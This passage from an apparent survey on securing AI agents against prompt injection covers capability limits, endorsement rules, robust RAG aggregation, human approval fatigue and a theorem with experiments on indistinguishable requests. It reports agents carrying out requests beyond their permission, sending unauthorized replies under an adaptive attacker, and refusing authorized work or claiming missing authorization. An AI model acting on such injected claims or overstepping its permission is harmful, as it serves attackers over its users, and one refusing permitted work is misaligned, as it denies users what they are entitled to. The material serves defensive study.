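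A limit on the number of calls has the same weakness as approving a tool. If the agent may send one message, an injection can make it send the attacker's message before the planned one. The limit works only if the agent sends the planned message before reading anything untrusted.

L3M treats build instructions similarly to Alice's exact reply. A person approves a particular set of files, and the software stores a fingerprint of their contents. If an agent changes any of those files, the approval no longer applies.

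If the user had to approve the exact call, the meeting assistant would show them the date, time and guests, then create only that event. This limits the attacker to events that the user accepts. It helps only if the user reads the details, which people who approve requests all day often stop doing. The user may also approve a clear request from someone lying about who they are.

### When the permitted tools are the dangerous ones

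A monitor that denies every call is relatively secure, because neither the real agent nor the reference agent reveals anything, but it also makes the agent useless. Relative security measures only leaks, so a designer has to test separately whether the agent still does its job. Miller and Shapiro had already argued in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) that access control should be judged partly by how well it lets people share the access they need to cooperate.

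Removing a tool can even turn a pass into a failure. Suppose the plan includes emailing a report to someone, and an injection makes the agent send that person the same report through a web request. The agent passes because the reference agent reveals the report too. If the monitor blocks the email, the reference agent reveals nothing, so the web request counts as a leak, although the recipient learns no more than before.

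Relative security also doesn't cover harm that leaks no information. An injection can delete the user's files or fill the calendar with false appointments without violating it. A fence would stop these acts if it revoked the tools involved, but the theorem doesn't guarantee protection against them.

Least authority reduces such harm by removing tools the task doesn't need, but a payment agent needs to make payments. If an attacker forges a $50,000 invoice, the agent is authorized to pay it. A limit on payment size reduces the loss but also stops the agent from paying genuine invoices above the limit.

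Hardy's idea can narrow the permission further. The account number in an invoice is only a name, like BILL, and an agent that will pay any account it reads about is a confused deputy. Its user could instead give it a capability for each known supplier, tied to that supplier's real bank account and capped at a monthly amount. The agent then couldn't pay a different account listed in a forged invoice. If the forgery copied a real supplier's details, the money would go to that supplier, who could return it. When a new supplier sends its first invoice, someone would still have to decide whether the supplier exists and owns the account.

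## Checking content before acting on it

A company that gets its first invoice from a new supplier has to decide whether to pay into the account printed on it. Strict labels would always block the payment, because the account number came from an email. To allow the payment, the system has to start treating the number as trusted, usually after a check. Security researchers call this endorsement.

A check reduces the range of content that can lead to an action, but an attacker can still trigger the most harmful action allowed by any content that passes. Even a check that is very strict about one property of the content can leave the sender in control of everything else.

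### Endorsing a value

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes an agent that acknowledges incoming emails and puts each email's category in the subject line of its reply. A quarantined model reads the email and picks the category, so the category is untrusted and the email tool would reject it. The program therefore maps the model's answer to a small set of known tags and endorses the result as trusted. The sender can still influence which tag appears. This hardly matters in a subject line, but it would if one of the tags triggered a refund.

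*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a computer-use agent that approves values from untrusted content without asking anyone. If a forum post names a software package, for example, ordinary software compares the name with an expected value. The agent doesn't ask a second model to check the name, because the name might contain text that sways that model. An attacker can make the comparison fail, which may stop the agent from finishing its task, but can't get the agent to accept a name they chose.

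Other tools in the same agent look up a name in a vetted registry or a file in an approved list. On its own, a check against a registry of 1,000 packages would still let the attacker choose any one of them, which is about 10 bits of choice, so the result would be only as safe as the worst package in the registry.

### Keeping attackers out of the decision

Attackers may also try to use an endorsement to learn a secret. Research on this began with declassification, in which a program deliberately releases secret data. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) gives the example of a program that publishes *u* × *s*, where *s* is a secret number and *u* is untrusted. An attacker learns nothing by setting *u* to 0 but learns *s* by setting it to 1. Robust declassification forbids such programs by requiring that an attacker who interferes learn no more than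 one who only watches.

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) showed in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* that endorsement needs a rule to match robust declassification, which doesn't let untrusted data influence a release. In one of their examples, a program compares a user's password guess with the stored password and releases the result, so it has to endorse the guess first. But the guess is also labeled secret, which means a faulty part of the program could pass in the stored password itself as the guess. The older rules allow this, and it lets an attacker log in without knowing the password.

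Another example is a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer they both trust, and the label on Alice's bid requires both bidders' consent before anyone reads it. Bob can't read her bid, but the labels let him compute with it, so he bids "Alice's bid plus one". The auctioneer endorses both bids and opens them, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

Transparent endorsement, a rule from Cecchetti and colleagues, blocks both attacks. It lets a program endorse a value only if the people who supplied it could read it. Roughly, the rule requires *W* ⊆ *S*, where *W* is the set of people who supplied or altered the value and *S* is the set who may read it. The rule blocks Bob's bid because he can't read the number it depends on.

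An agent could have the same flaw as the password checker. Suppose a company's agent accepts new bank details from anyone who quotes the reference number of the last payment. A quarantined model extracts the number from the email, and software compares it with the company's records. If the model can also see those records, an injection in the email could make it return the correct number from them, even if the sender never knew it. Giving the model only the email prevents this.

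Cecchetti and colleagues say a program has nonmalleable information flow if it satisfies both robust declassification and transparent endorsement. They designed a small programming language and proved that its rules enforce this property. The term "nonmalleable" comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one.

These rules concern who could read or influence a value, not whether it is true. A fraudster can read every word of an invoice they invent, so transparent endorsement doesn't block it.

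### Proof of origin

A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message. The sender's software computes a number from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can test that number against the message. If someone changes a single character of the message, the test fails.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, cites a published case in which a stranger took over an agent in a new channel by changing their display name to match its owner's. The design attaches a record of the sender's identity, the channel and the time to each incoming message. Software writes this record, so a sender can't forge one by typing it. However, the design relies on instructing the model to believe only the record. It would be safer for software to read the record and refuse a payment request from anyone but the owner.

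An attacker who can't forge a signature can still write anything under their own name. They can also break into an honest supplier's mailbox and send signed messages from there. Or they can resend an old signed invoice, which the agent would pay twice unless it checks invoice numbers. Forwarded mail is harder to handle. If a manager forwards a stranger's email, the signature correctly shows that the manager sent it, but the stranger wrote the text the agent might act on.

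Proof of origin works best when the user already knows who may ask for what. The meeting assistant could create events from colleagues' signed requests and hold strangers' requests for the user to review. A stranger would then have to compromise a colleague's account to add an event without that review.

### Content that anyone can verify

A recipient can accept some content from anyone because it can test the content itself. In 1997, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, a way to run programs from untrusted suppliers. The recipient sets a safety rule, such as never touching memory outside a certain area. The supplier sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule, and a small checker on the recipient's machine tests the proof against the program. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the program still obeys the rule. The check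 covers only that rule, so a program can pass it and still compute the wrong answer.

The more answers that would pass an agent's check, the more choice an attacker has. If an agent asks for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, only 83 and 97 pass. A hostile helper can refuse to answer but can't steer the agent with a false answer. If the agent asks for a direct flight under $400, a booking site can offer one at $399 when another costs $250. The offer passes, and the user pays $149 more than necessary. A stranger's bug fix may also pass all of a project's tests and still contain a flaw that the tests don't cover.

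*Trident* (2026), an agent design that uses three models, checks the amount on an invoice before paying it. One model extracts the amount, which is untrusted, and the payment rule accepts it if it is below a cap. Labels block payments to untrusted recipients. With a cap of $5,000, whoever wrote the invoice could still choose among about 500,000 amounts in cents, and the user could lose nearly $5,000.

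Trident also has budgets that limit how much information its planning model can get from untrusted content, an amount that ordinary labels don't measure. When the agent pays an untrusted amount, the account balance becomes untrusted too. Otherwise the planning model could work out the amount from the balance without using any of its budget.

### Agreement among several sources

When an agent can't test an answer, it can ask several sources and compare. Suppose it asks five shops for the price of a part. Four answer honestly with $98, $100, $101 and $103, and an attacker chooses the fifth price, *x*. The median is the third of the five prices in order:

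- If *x* is 100 or less, the median is 100.
- If *x* is between 100 and 101, the median is *x*.
- If *x* is 101 or more, the median is 101.

The attacker can therefore choose only a result between $100 and $101, whereas a false price of $1,000 would raise the average to $280.40.

The protection weakens as the attacker adds more prices. (With an even number of prices, the median is the average of the middle two.)

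| False prices added to the four honest ones | Medians the attacker can choose |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100 to $101 |
| 2 | $99 to $102 |
| 3 | $98 to $103 |
| 4 | No upper limit |

While false prices are in the minority, the median stays within the range of the honest ones.

Written answers are harder to combine, because "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. Much of the work on this problem concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using documents that a search returns. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced an early defence called RobustRAG. Its keyword version builds on the idea of reading each document separately:

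1. The model answers the question from each passage on its own.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer.
3. It keeps the keywords whose counts reach a threshold.
4. The model answers again from the question and those keywords, without seeing any passage.

One bad passage can add at most 1 to a keyword's count, so the researchers can work out the worst case for a question. Some keywords from the honest passages will be kept whatever the attacker writes, some will be dropped, and the attacker can choose whether those just below the threshold are kept. The researchers run the model on every combination of these borderline keywords. If it answers correctly each time, no text in the bad passage can make the system answer that question wrongly.

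With one bad passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues used this method or a second one, which combines the model's word probabilities, to certify 26 to 38 percent of short-answer questions. They certified 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions, for which a majority vote is enough. These figures are minimums. Under the attacks they tried, RobustRAG answered 51 to 72 percent of the short-answer questions correctly, compared with 1 to 41 percent for undefended systems. Certification requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so users can't rely on it to check whether a live answer is safe.

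Reducing documents to keywords also loses information. With Llama 2, the keyword method lowered the quality of short biographies from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100 without an attack. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps whole documents. The model answers from each document separately, and another model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of documents that rank higher in the search results. With GPT-4o-mini, this method scored 80.1 on biographies, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG. When an attacker controlled the top-ranked document, the scores were 77.9 and 60.4.

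The two groups disagree about search rankings. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on them, because attackers can manipulate them. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have been improving their defenses against such manipulation for more than two decades, so a top result is harder to corrupt than a low one. That seems right for popular questions, but an obscure question may have so few relevant pages that an attacker can write most of the top ten. Shen and colleagues' method also assumes that malicious answers contradict honest ones, so it may miss a false detail that no honest page mentions.

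Two systems from 2026 compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms all 56 possible groups of three from eight retrieved texts and picks one near the center of the majority. One bad text leaves 35 groups clean, which is still a majority, but two leave only 20, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Even with one bad text, the guarantee only limits how far the chosen embedding can move. It doesn't ensure that the answer is true. The limit is also loose. In Tan and colleagues' tests, it averaged between 48 and 134 degrees, depending on the model, dataset and attack, where 180 degrees means opposite directions. The measured results were much better than the limit suggests, with attacks succeeding at most 9 percent of the time.

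*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to measure how each document shifts the likely answer, and discards documents whose effect is far from that of the majority. When one document in ten was malicious, attacks succeeded 3 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 65 percent without a defence. When there was no attack, the filter lowered average accuracy across three models and three sets of questions from about 76 to 70 percent.

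| System | What the proof covers | Main condition | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Correct answers to a share of test questions | Few bad passages, such as 1 in 10 | 1.16 to 3.65 times the usual running time |
| ReliabilityRAG | A high chance of excluding every bad document, if there are enough documents | At most a fifth are bad, and the model rarely misjudges contradictions | A model call per document and a test of every pair |
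| PRA-RAG | A limit on how far the embedding moves | More than half of the groups are clean | About 6 seconds per question, against about 26 for RobustRAG |
| RAGSentinel | Exclusion of every bad document | Fewer than half are bad, and they stand clearly apart from the rest | About 1 second per question, against 0.5 without it |

All four systems depend on the attacker controlling only a minority of the sources. RobustRAG cannot certify anything once half the passages are bad. Quan and colleagues found that RAGSentinel gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one when four or more documents in ten were bad.

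An attacker who can invent sources may have little difficulty holding a majority. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such an attacker can overwhelm any process that counts agents, and compares this to fake product reviews. It also describes an experiment in which a few compromised agents argued so confidently in a debate that they drew the others toward the attacker's answer. Sources don't provide independent votes if they can influence each other or if they all copied the same press release.

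Proof of origin can help here. If the agent asks only shops the user already buys from and counts each shop's answer once, the attacker has to compromise several real businesses. But when honest sources disagree, a single false vote can still decide which of their answers wins.

### Asking a person

Many agents ask their user to approve risky actions. People who see too many of these requests stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

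The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

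Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 percent. Humans caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to only 89.6 percent.

Anthropic sells this product and published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake wouldn't have affected them, and people might be more careful with their own files. Still, Anthropic's customers approve 97 percent of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

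Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose which to use, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The automated check still missed 7 percent of the attacks designed by the testing firm Apollo Research after Anthropic had strengthened it against them.

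*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar problems outside Anthropic's tests. It examined 290 reports about agents and their users' files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these and uninformative approval requests in 31, so a few involved both. Some users had turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Others were shown a command but not what it would do. For example, a short command to run a script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

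An attacker facing a human reviewer can therefore try to make a harmful action look ordinary, or wait until the reviewer has approved fifty harmless ones. Asking the reviewer for approval less often should help. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Plans also give people more to disagree with, so closer reading doesn't explain the whole difference.

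Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Their review helps most when they know something the agent doesn't. If an agent asks an accounts clerk to approve a request emailed by an apparent supplier, a clerk who reads only the approval request has little more information than the agent had. If the clerk phones the supplier on a number from last year's contract, the answer comes from a source that the email's author probably doesn't control. The clerk can't make this check for a new supplier, because there is no earlier contract.

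## Acting on claims that cannot be checked

An employee emails a company's AI assistant to ask for a travel refund and writes that the department head has approved it. The assistant should arrange the refund if this is true and not otherwise, but the email reads the same either way. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use this example to argue that no defence can fully remove the tradeoff between usefulness and safety.

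Even a model that never mistook data for instructions would have to decide whether to believe the claim about the department head. A label would correctly mark the claim as untrusted, but an untrusted claim may still be true. A signature would prove that the employee wrote the email, but it would not prove that the head approved anything. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026), a paper about agents that choose between competing products, reports that one model cited a valid signature as a reason to believe a false claim about a third party.

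### The theorem

Let *w* be the true situation when the agent decides, including facts it can't see. Let *O*(*w*) be everything the agent has to go on in that situation, which includes the email, the conversation, its memory and the results of any checks. Now take two situations. In *w*⁺, the head approved the refund. In *w*⁻, nobody did, and an attacker has written the same email without contradicting anything the agent has verified. The theorem applies when

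*O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻).

Let *p* be the probability that the agent arranges the refund after observing this. Since it observes the same thing in both situations, *p* is the same in both. It obeys the attack with probability *p* and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*, so

P(obeys the attack) + P(blocks the honest request) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

At least one of the two error rates must therefore be at least 50 percent. If an agent always responds to the same observation in the same way, one of the rates is 100 percent. A more intelligent agent does no better, because *p* already stands for the result of whatever reasoning it applies.

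An agent may be able to choose among several checks, or decide how much checking to do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state in a corollary that such an agent still faces the tradeoff if every available choice leaves some action with two situations that the agent cannot tell apart.

Honest and false requests are often similar but not identical, and a standard result in statistics extends the theorem to this case. Suppose a check passes 95 percent of honest requests and 10 percent of false ones. An agent that acts only on requests that pass will obey 10 percent of false requests and block 5 percent of honest ones, so its error rates sum to 15 percent. In general, the sum can't fall below 1 − δ, where δ is the largest difference, over all sets of possible observations, between how likely an honest request and a false one are to produce an observation in the set. In this example δ is 0.85, and the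 theorem is the case where δ is 0.

### When two situations look alike

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem doesn't prove that such a pair exists in every deployment, and that a correct check removes the pair. For example, if department heads record their approvals in a system that nobody else can write to, the assistant can tell the two situations apart by looking up the refund. It can no longer do so if someone steals a head's password.

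The theorem also requires the action to be appropriate in one of the two situations. If no honest refund email could make it right to forward the user's mailbox, the agent can always refuse to forward it without losing anything. An attacker who relies on the theorem can therefore get only what an honest sender could have got with the same email. The attacker can still steer the agent in harmful ways, but has far less than full control.

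Many ambiguous texts don't meet the condition either. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document containing an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. The instruction is just content if the user asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The agent has the user's request, so it can tell these cases apart, whereas a filter that reads only the document can't. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues that such filters can improve only up to a point, because the text alone doesn't show whether it came from an authenticated source.

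Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the theorem directly in *SudoBench*. They wrote 135 pairs of office scenarios and gave them to ten language models. In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, one of which is to send out a client's contact list. The agent should comply if a verified colleague wrote the memo and refuse if an unverified outsider did. Other pairs vary what the user has permission to do.

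In the first condition, the software gave the model no information about authors or permissions, so both halves looked identical. Siu and colleagues found that four open-source agent systems work this way. The other conditions added a label naming each text's author, a list of permissions, or both. These error rates follow from their results:

| What the model was told | Carried out unauthorized requests | Failed authorized requests | Sum |
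|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.9% | 39.1% | 99.0% |
| Author of each text | 45.5% | 36.8% | 82.3% |
| Permissions | 16.7% | 39.0% | 55.7% |
| Both | 14.5% | 37.1% | 51.6% |
| Both, and software blocks every unauthorized call | 0% | 37.1% | 37.1% |

The theorem predicts a sum of 100 percent for the first row, and the small difference from that is random variation. A model that acts with probability *p*, independently each time, gets both halves of a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25 percent. The ten models averaged 5.8 percent.

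The extra information made the models much less likely to carry out unauthorized requests, but hardly changed how often they failed to carry out authorized ones. The theorem doesn't explain the remaining failures, because the models had the information they needed. In a review of 500 failures on authorized requests, the model refused in 22 percent because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data. In another 12 percent, it claimed that some authorization was missing, although the software hadn't reported this. The test itself also caused some failures, as 15 percent of those on authorized requests ended at its five-turn limit when the models had both kinds of information.

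The last row is a calculation, not a separate run. Software could check each call against a list and block those that exceed a user's permissions. To block only the calls that an outsider's memo caused, it would have to identify which text led the model to make each call.

### When acting is still worthwhile

The two errors rarely cost the same, so an agent may do well to act on a claim it can't check. As an invented example, suppose a company receives 1,000 honest refund requests a year, each for $400. If the assistant acts on an honest request immediately, it saves $20 of staff time compared with passing the request to a person. If it acts on a false request, the company loses $400. With *m* false requests a year, acting on all of them is worth

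1,000 × $20 − *m* × $400.

The company gains money as long as *m*, the number of false requests, is below 50. With ten false requests, it gains $16,000 a year, even though the assistant obeys all of them. In general, acting is worthwhile when the ratio of false to honest requests is lower than the ratio of the benefit from an honest request to the loss from a false one. If the assistant saved the same $20 by making $50,000 payments, the company would gain only if there were fewer than one false request for every 2,500 honest ones.

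Now suppose someone can phone the department head, which costs $15 in staff time per request and always gives the right answer.

| False requests per year | Act on every request | Phone about every request | Pass every request to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +$16,000 | +$4,850 | $0 |
| 50 | $0 | +$4,250 | $0 |
| 100 | −$20,000 | +$3,500 | $0 |

Phoning becomes the better choice once there are 39 or more false requests a year. Below that, the check costs more than the fraud.

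These figures assume that the number of false requests doesn't depend on what the assistant does. In practice, fraud that works attracts more fraud. Suppose fraudsters send 100*p* false requests a year when the assistant acts on unchecked requests with probability *p*. The yearly value of acting is then

*p* × ($20,000 − 100*p* × $400) = $20,000*p* − $40,000*p*².

An assistant that always acts now loses $20,000 a year. The best value of *p* is now a quarter, which means acting on a random quarter of the requests and gains $2,500. When the number of attacks was fixed, the best *p* was always 0 or 1. Phoning about every request gains $5,000, because false requests never succeed and, under the same assumption, fraudsters stop sending them.

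*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) models phishing as a game of this kind, in which the sender anticipates how the receiver will reason. In its worked example, the receiver falls for 25.4 percent of the messages once both sides have settled on their strategies. That receiver would also ignore an identical honest message 74.6 percent of the time.

### Contextual integrity

To decide whether an action is appropriate, an agent needs to know more than what an email says. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian organize the relevant facts using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed the theory partly because existing ones dealt poorly with surveillance in public places. On this theory, each social setting has its own norms about what information people may share and where it may go. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) gives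 the example that discussing one's physical condition is appropriate in a medical setting, but discussing one's salary is not.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, which is different from secrecy. She specifies each norm with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may flow. For example, a video camera in a street changes the transmission principle even if any passer-by could see the same people, because people can see who is looking at them on the street but not who is watching through the camera.

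Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the five parameters from sharing information to taking actions. The refund email might look like this:

| Parameter | Question for an agent | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The employee, or someone posing as the employee |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company, which pays |
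| Information type | What action does the request call for? | A payment |
| Transmission principle | What authority permits the action? | The department head's approval |

An attacker can supply a false value for one of these parameters, such as an approval that never happened, or leave all five accurate and mislead the agent about whether the action is a good idea. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's examples, an email asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming the meeting serves the user if this is true, but the email is an attack if the sender made it up.

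The extension goes beyond the theory's original purpose, since a refund is not mainly a flow of personal information. In *Position* (2025), Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that research on language models applies contextual integrity inadequately, often by leaving out some of its parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian keep all five, but they acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about norms and that norms vary between cultures and organizations. Their theorem avoids this problem because it takes as given which actions are appropriate, so it does not depend on contextual integrity.

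The parameters are still useful as a list of what to check. In the refund example, a signature can establish the sender and payroll records can supply the bank account, which leaves only the approval in doubt. A false approval would then send money to a real employee, whom the company could ask to return it. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes checking trust this way, for each argument instead of for a whole tool call. It concludes that part of the tradeoff between security and usefulness comes from applying trust rules too coarsely and isn't inherent in using outside information.

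### How well agents use the context they have

Most of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments test how agents judge a situation when they do have enough information to act correctly. For the first, they generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differ in a single clause, and only one claims an authorization that the user might not have given.

Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection filter, scored all 8,400 emails. Their AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen email with the claim a higher score than a randomly chosen email without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

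This result is limited evidence about the filters, because Meta trained them to detect injected commands and these emails contain none. Whether the claimed authorization is real depends on what the user has said, which is not part of the filter's input. A filter with a perfect score would be detecting claims of authority, so it would also block true ones.

The second experiment gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies. Its instructions allowed replies when appropriate, for example when the user had authorized them. In half of the tests the user asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. In the other half the user asked for replies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, with a version trained to resist injections using Meta SecAlign's method.

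| Share of emails answered | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| User asked only to read, email claims authorization | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| User asked only to read, no such claim | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| User asked for replies, email claims authorization | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| User asked for replies, no such claim | 97.3% | 99.7% |

The model with security training sent far more unauthorized replies than the model without it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught it to resist only familiar-looking injections, or may have conflicted with instructions that permit some actions and not others. But the false claims of authority raised each model's rate of unauthorized replies by only about 3 or 4 percentage points. Both models sent most of their unauthorized replies for some other reason, since they also answered emails that claimed no authority.

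Training the model not to act on suspicious text also seems to have made it less likely to mention that text to the user. On a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people, neither the original model nor the trained version sent anything. But when Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked the models to flag suspicious content, the original flagged 89.8 percent of the injections and the trained version only 54.6 percent.

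### An attacker that adapts

In the third experiment, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as an attacker and tried to make another copy, the assistant, send emails when the user had asked only for something like a summary. The attacker knew the assistant's instructions, and after each failure it received feedback on how the assistant had interpreted the email. It made three separate series of up to 15 attempts for each of 150 scenarios.

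The attacker succeeded in 145 scenarios (96.7 percent), compared with one (0.67 percent) for the unrevised emails from the first experiment. Revision explains only part of this gap, because the attacker's first email worked 61.4 percent of the time. Most of the advantage seems to have come from knowing beforehand what sort of claim the assistant tends to believe.

The most successful emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, with success rates of 63.3 percent on GPT-5.4, 89.3 percent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. These models are all older than the ones that did well in the vendors' tests in the second half of 2026. Those tests used different attacks, so they don't show how a newer model would do against these emails.

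Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tried an attacker that was allowed to argue only from people's interests and values, without inventing any permission. It rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded 79.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.2, but the attacker often broke its rules and implied that the user had agreed, so they don't treat that figure as a firm measurement.

The theorem doesn't explain the 96.7 percent figure. In all 150 scenarios, the user had asked the assistant only to read, and that request reached the assistant separately from the email, which contained the claim of permission. The assistant therefore had enough information to know it shouldn't send anything, but it misjudged who had said what. Ordinary software would have avoided this mistake, because a plan fixed in advance would have contained no call to send an email, and a policy like FIDES's would have blocked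 the call once the model had read a stranger's text.

### History and explicit boundaries

Two more experiments involved no attacker. In the first, a user lets the assistant handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asks for something else. For example, a campaign manager tells the assistant to create and update tasks whenever Lena asks, and Lena then asks it to mark a task as high priority. The assistant should check with the manager. The experiment used 300 such scenarios, and in some runs the assistant first handled one to ten ordinary requests from the same colleague.

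| Carried out a request beyond its permission | No earlier requests | With earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The earlier requests helped the models infer what the user meant, and didn't make them noticeably less likely to do permitted tasks. Some of the "errors" are debatable, because a person could reasonably count a change of priority as an update. About a quarter of the scenarios are close calls of this kind, while others involve deleting emails or approving expenses. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also warn that an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges can shape what the agent later treats as normal.

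The last experiment put two requests in one email thread. In one of its 100 scenarios, a paralegal sends a message asking a lawyer's assistant to update the status of a case and to tell an outside law firm that the lawyer accepts a contract clause. The lawyer has permitted only the status update. When the user had said only what the assistant was allowed to do, GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65 percent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user also said that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

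One sentence from the user therefore prevented nearly all of these errors. Software could have enforced the same rule by holding any message addressed outside the company. But users can't state every boundary in advance, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that people usually delegate in casual, ambiguous language.

### Whether agents must always fall for injections

The title of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, goes further than the theorem. An agent that never acts on a claim it can't check will never fall for a false one, but it will also ignore every true one, which may make it useless for some jobs. The theorem rules out only an agent that avoids both errors. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian write in their discussion that a fully autonomous agent will always "face a tradeoff".

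The word "always" also depends on the corollary's assumption that some indistinguishable pair remains no matter what the agent can check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue for this informally, on the grounds that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of situations and each kind of check covers only some of them. Their argument is convincing for a general assistant that takes requests from anyone about anything, but much less so for an agent that only handles refunds, because the company knows which few facts matter and can keep a record of each.

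A company can also change who has to make a claim. *Standing, Not Truth* argues that when no available source shows whether a claim is true, the right approach is to decide who may say what about whom, not to check the claim itself. For refunds, the rule might be that only department heads can report their own approvals. The employee's statement would then not count, even if it were true. But the head could approve the refund with a single message, so an honest employee would face a short delay instead of a refusal.

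OpenAI's position is closer to what the theorem supports. In the statement Fortune quotes, the company compares prompt injection to "scams and social engineering on the web", which society limits but never eliminates.

### A human assistant with the same email

The proof isn't specific to language models. A human assistant who receives the refund email, with the same records and nobody to ask, also arranges the refund with some probability *p*, and the two error rates still add up to 1. People do make the expensive error. In business email compromise, criminals typically pose as an executive or a supplier to get someone to send money. IC3, the FBI's center for internet crime complaints, puts losses from this fraud in 2025 at $3 billion. Even so, few people would conclude that whoever writes to an accounts department controls it.

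However, a human assistant usually has more information than the email contains. They may know that the department head is on leave or never approves late claims, and they can ask a colleague. An employee who lies to them also risks being fired, which keeps false claims rare, whereas a stranger writing to a company's agent from another country risks very little.

Agents have the advantage of being able to look things up at almost no cost. If the company in the example replaced the $15 phone call with a 10-cent search of its approval records, checking every request would be worthwhile even if only one a year were false.

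OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead this worker sometimes, so it uses software to limit the refunds each customer can get and to flag likely phishing. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the controls that a person in the same job should have. It also expects that a maximally intelligent model could resist manipulation better than a person. That would help when there is some sign of deception to notice, but in the theorem's case there is none.

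The comparison with people no longer holds when a company uses many copies of one model. Clerks differ in experience and suspicions, so a lie that fools one may not fool the next, but copies of a model share the same weaknesses. The emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked most of the time even on models from OpenAI and Google.

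## What protected agents achieve when the task depends on the content

No agent can handle both an honest request and a false one correctly when the two look exactly alike. Most tasks aren't that hard, and for those researchers have to measure how much a defence reduces the agent's usefulness. Published results vary widely. CaMeL completed none of the tasks on one benchmark of content-dependent tasks, while a browser agent built on similar ideas completed more than 90% on another.

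### AgentDyn

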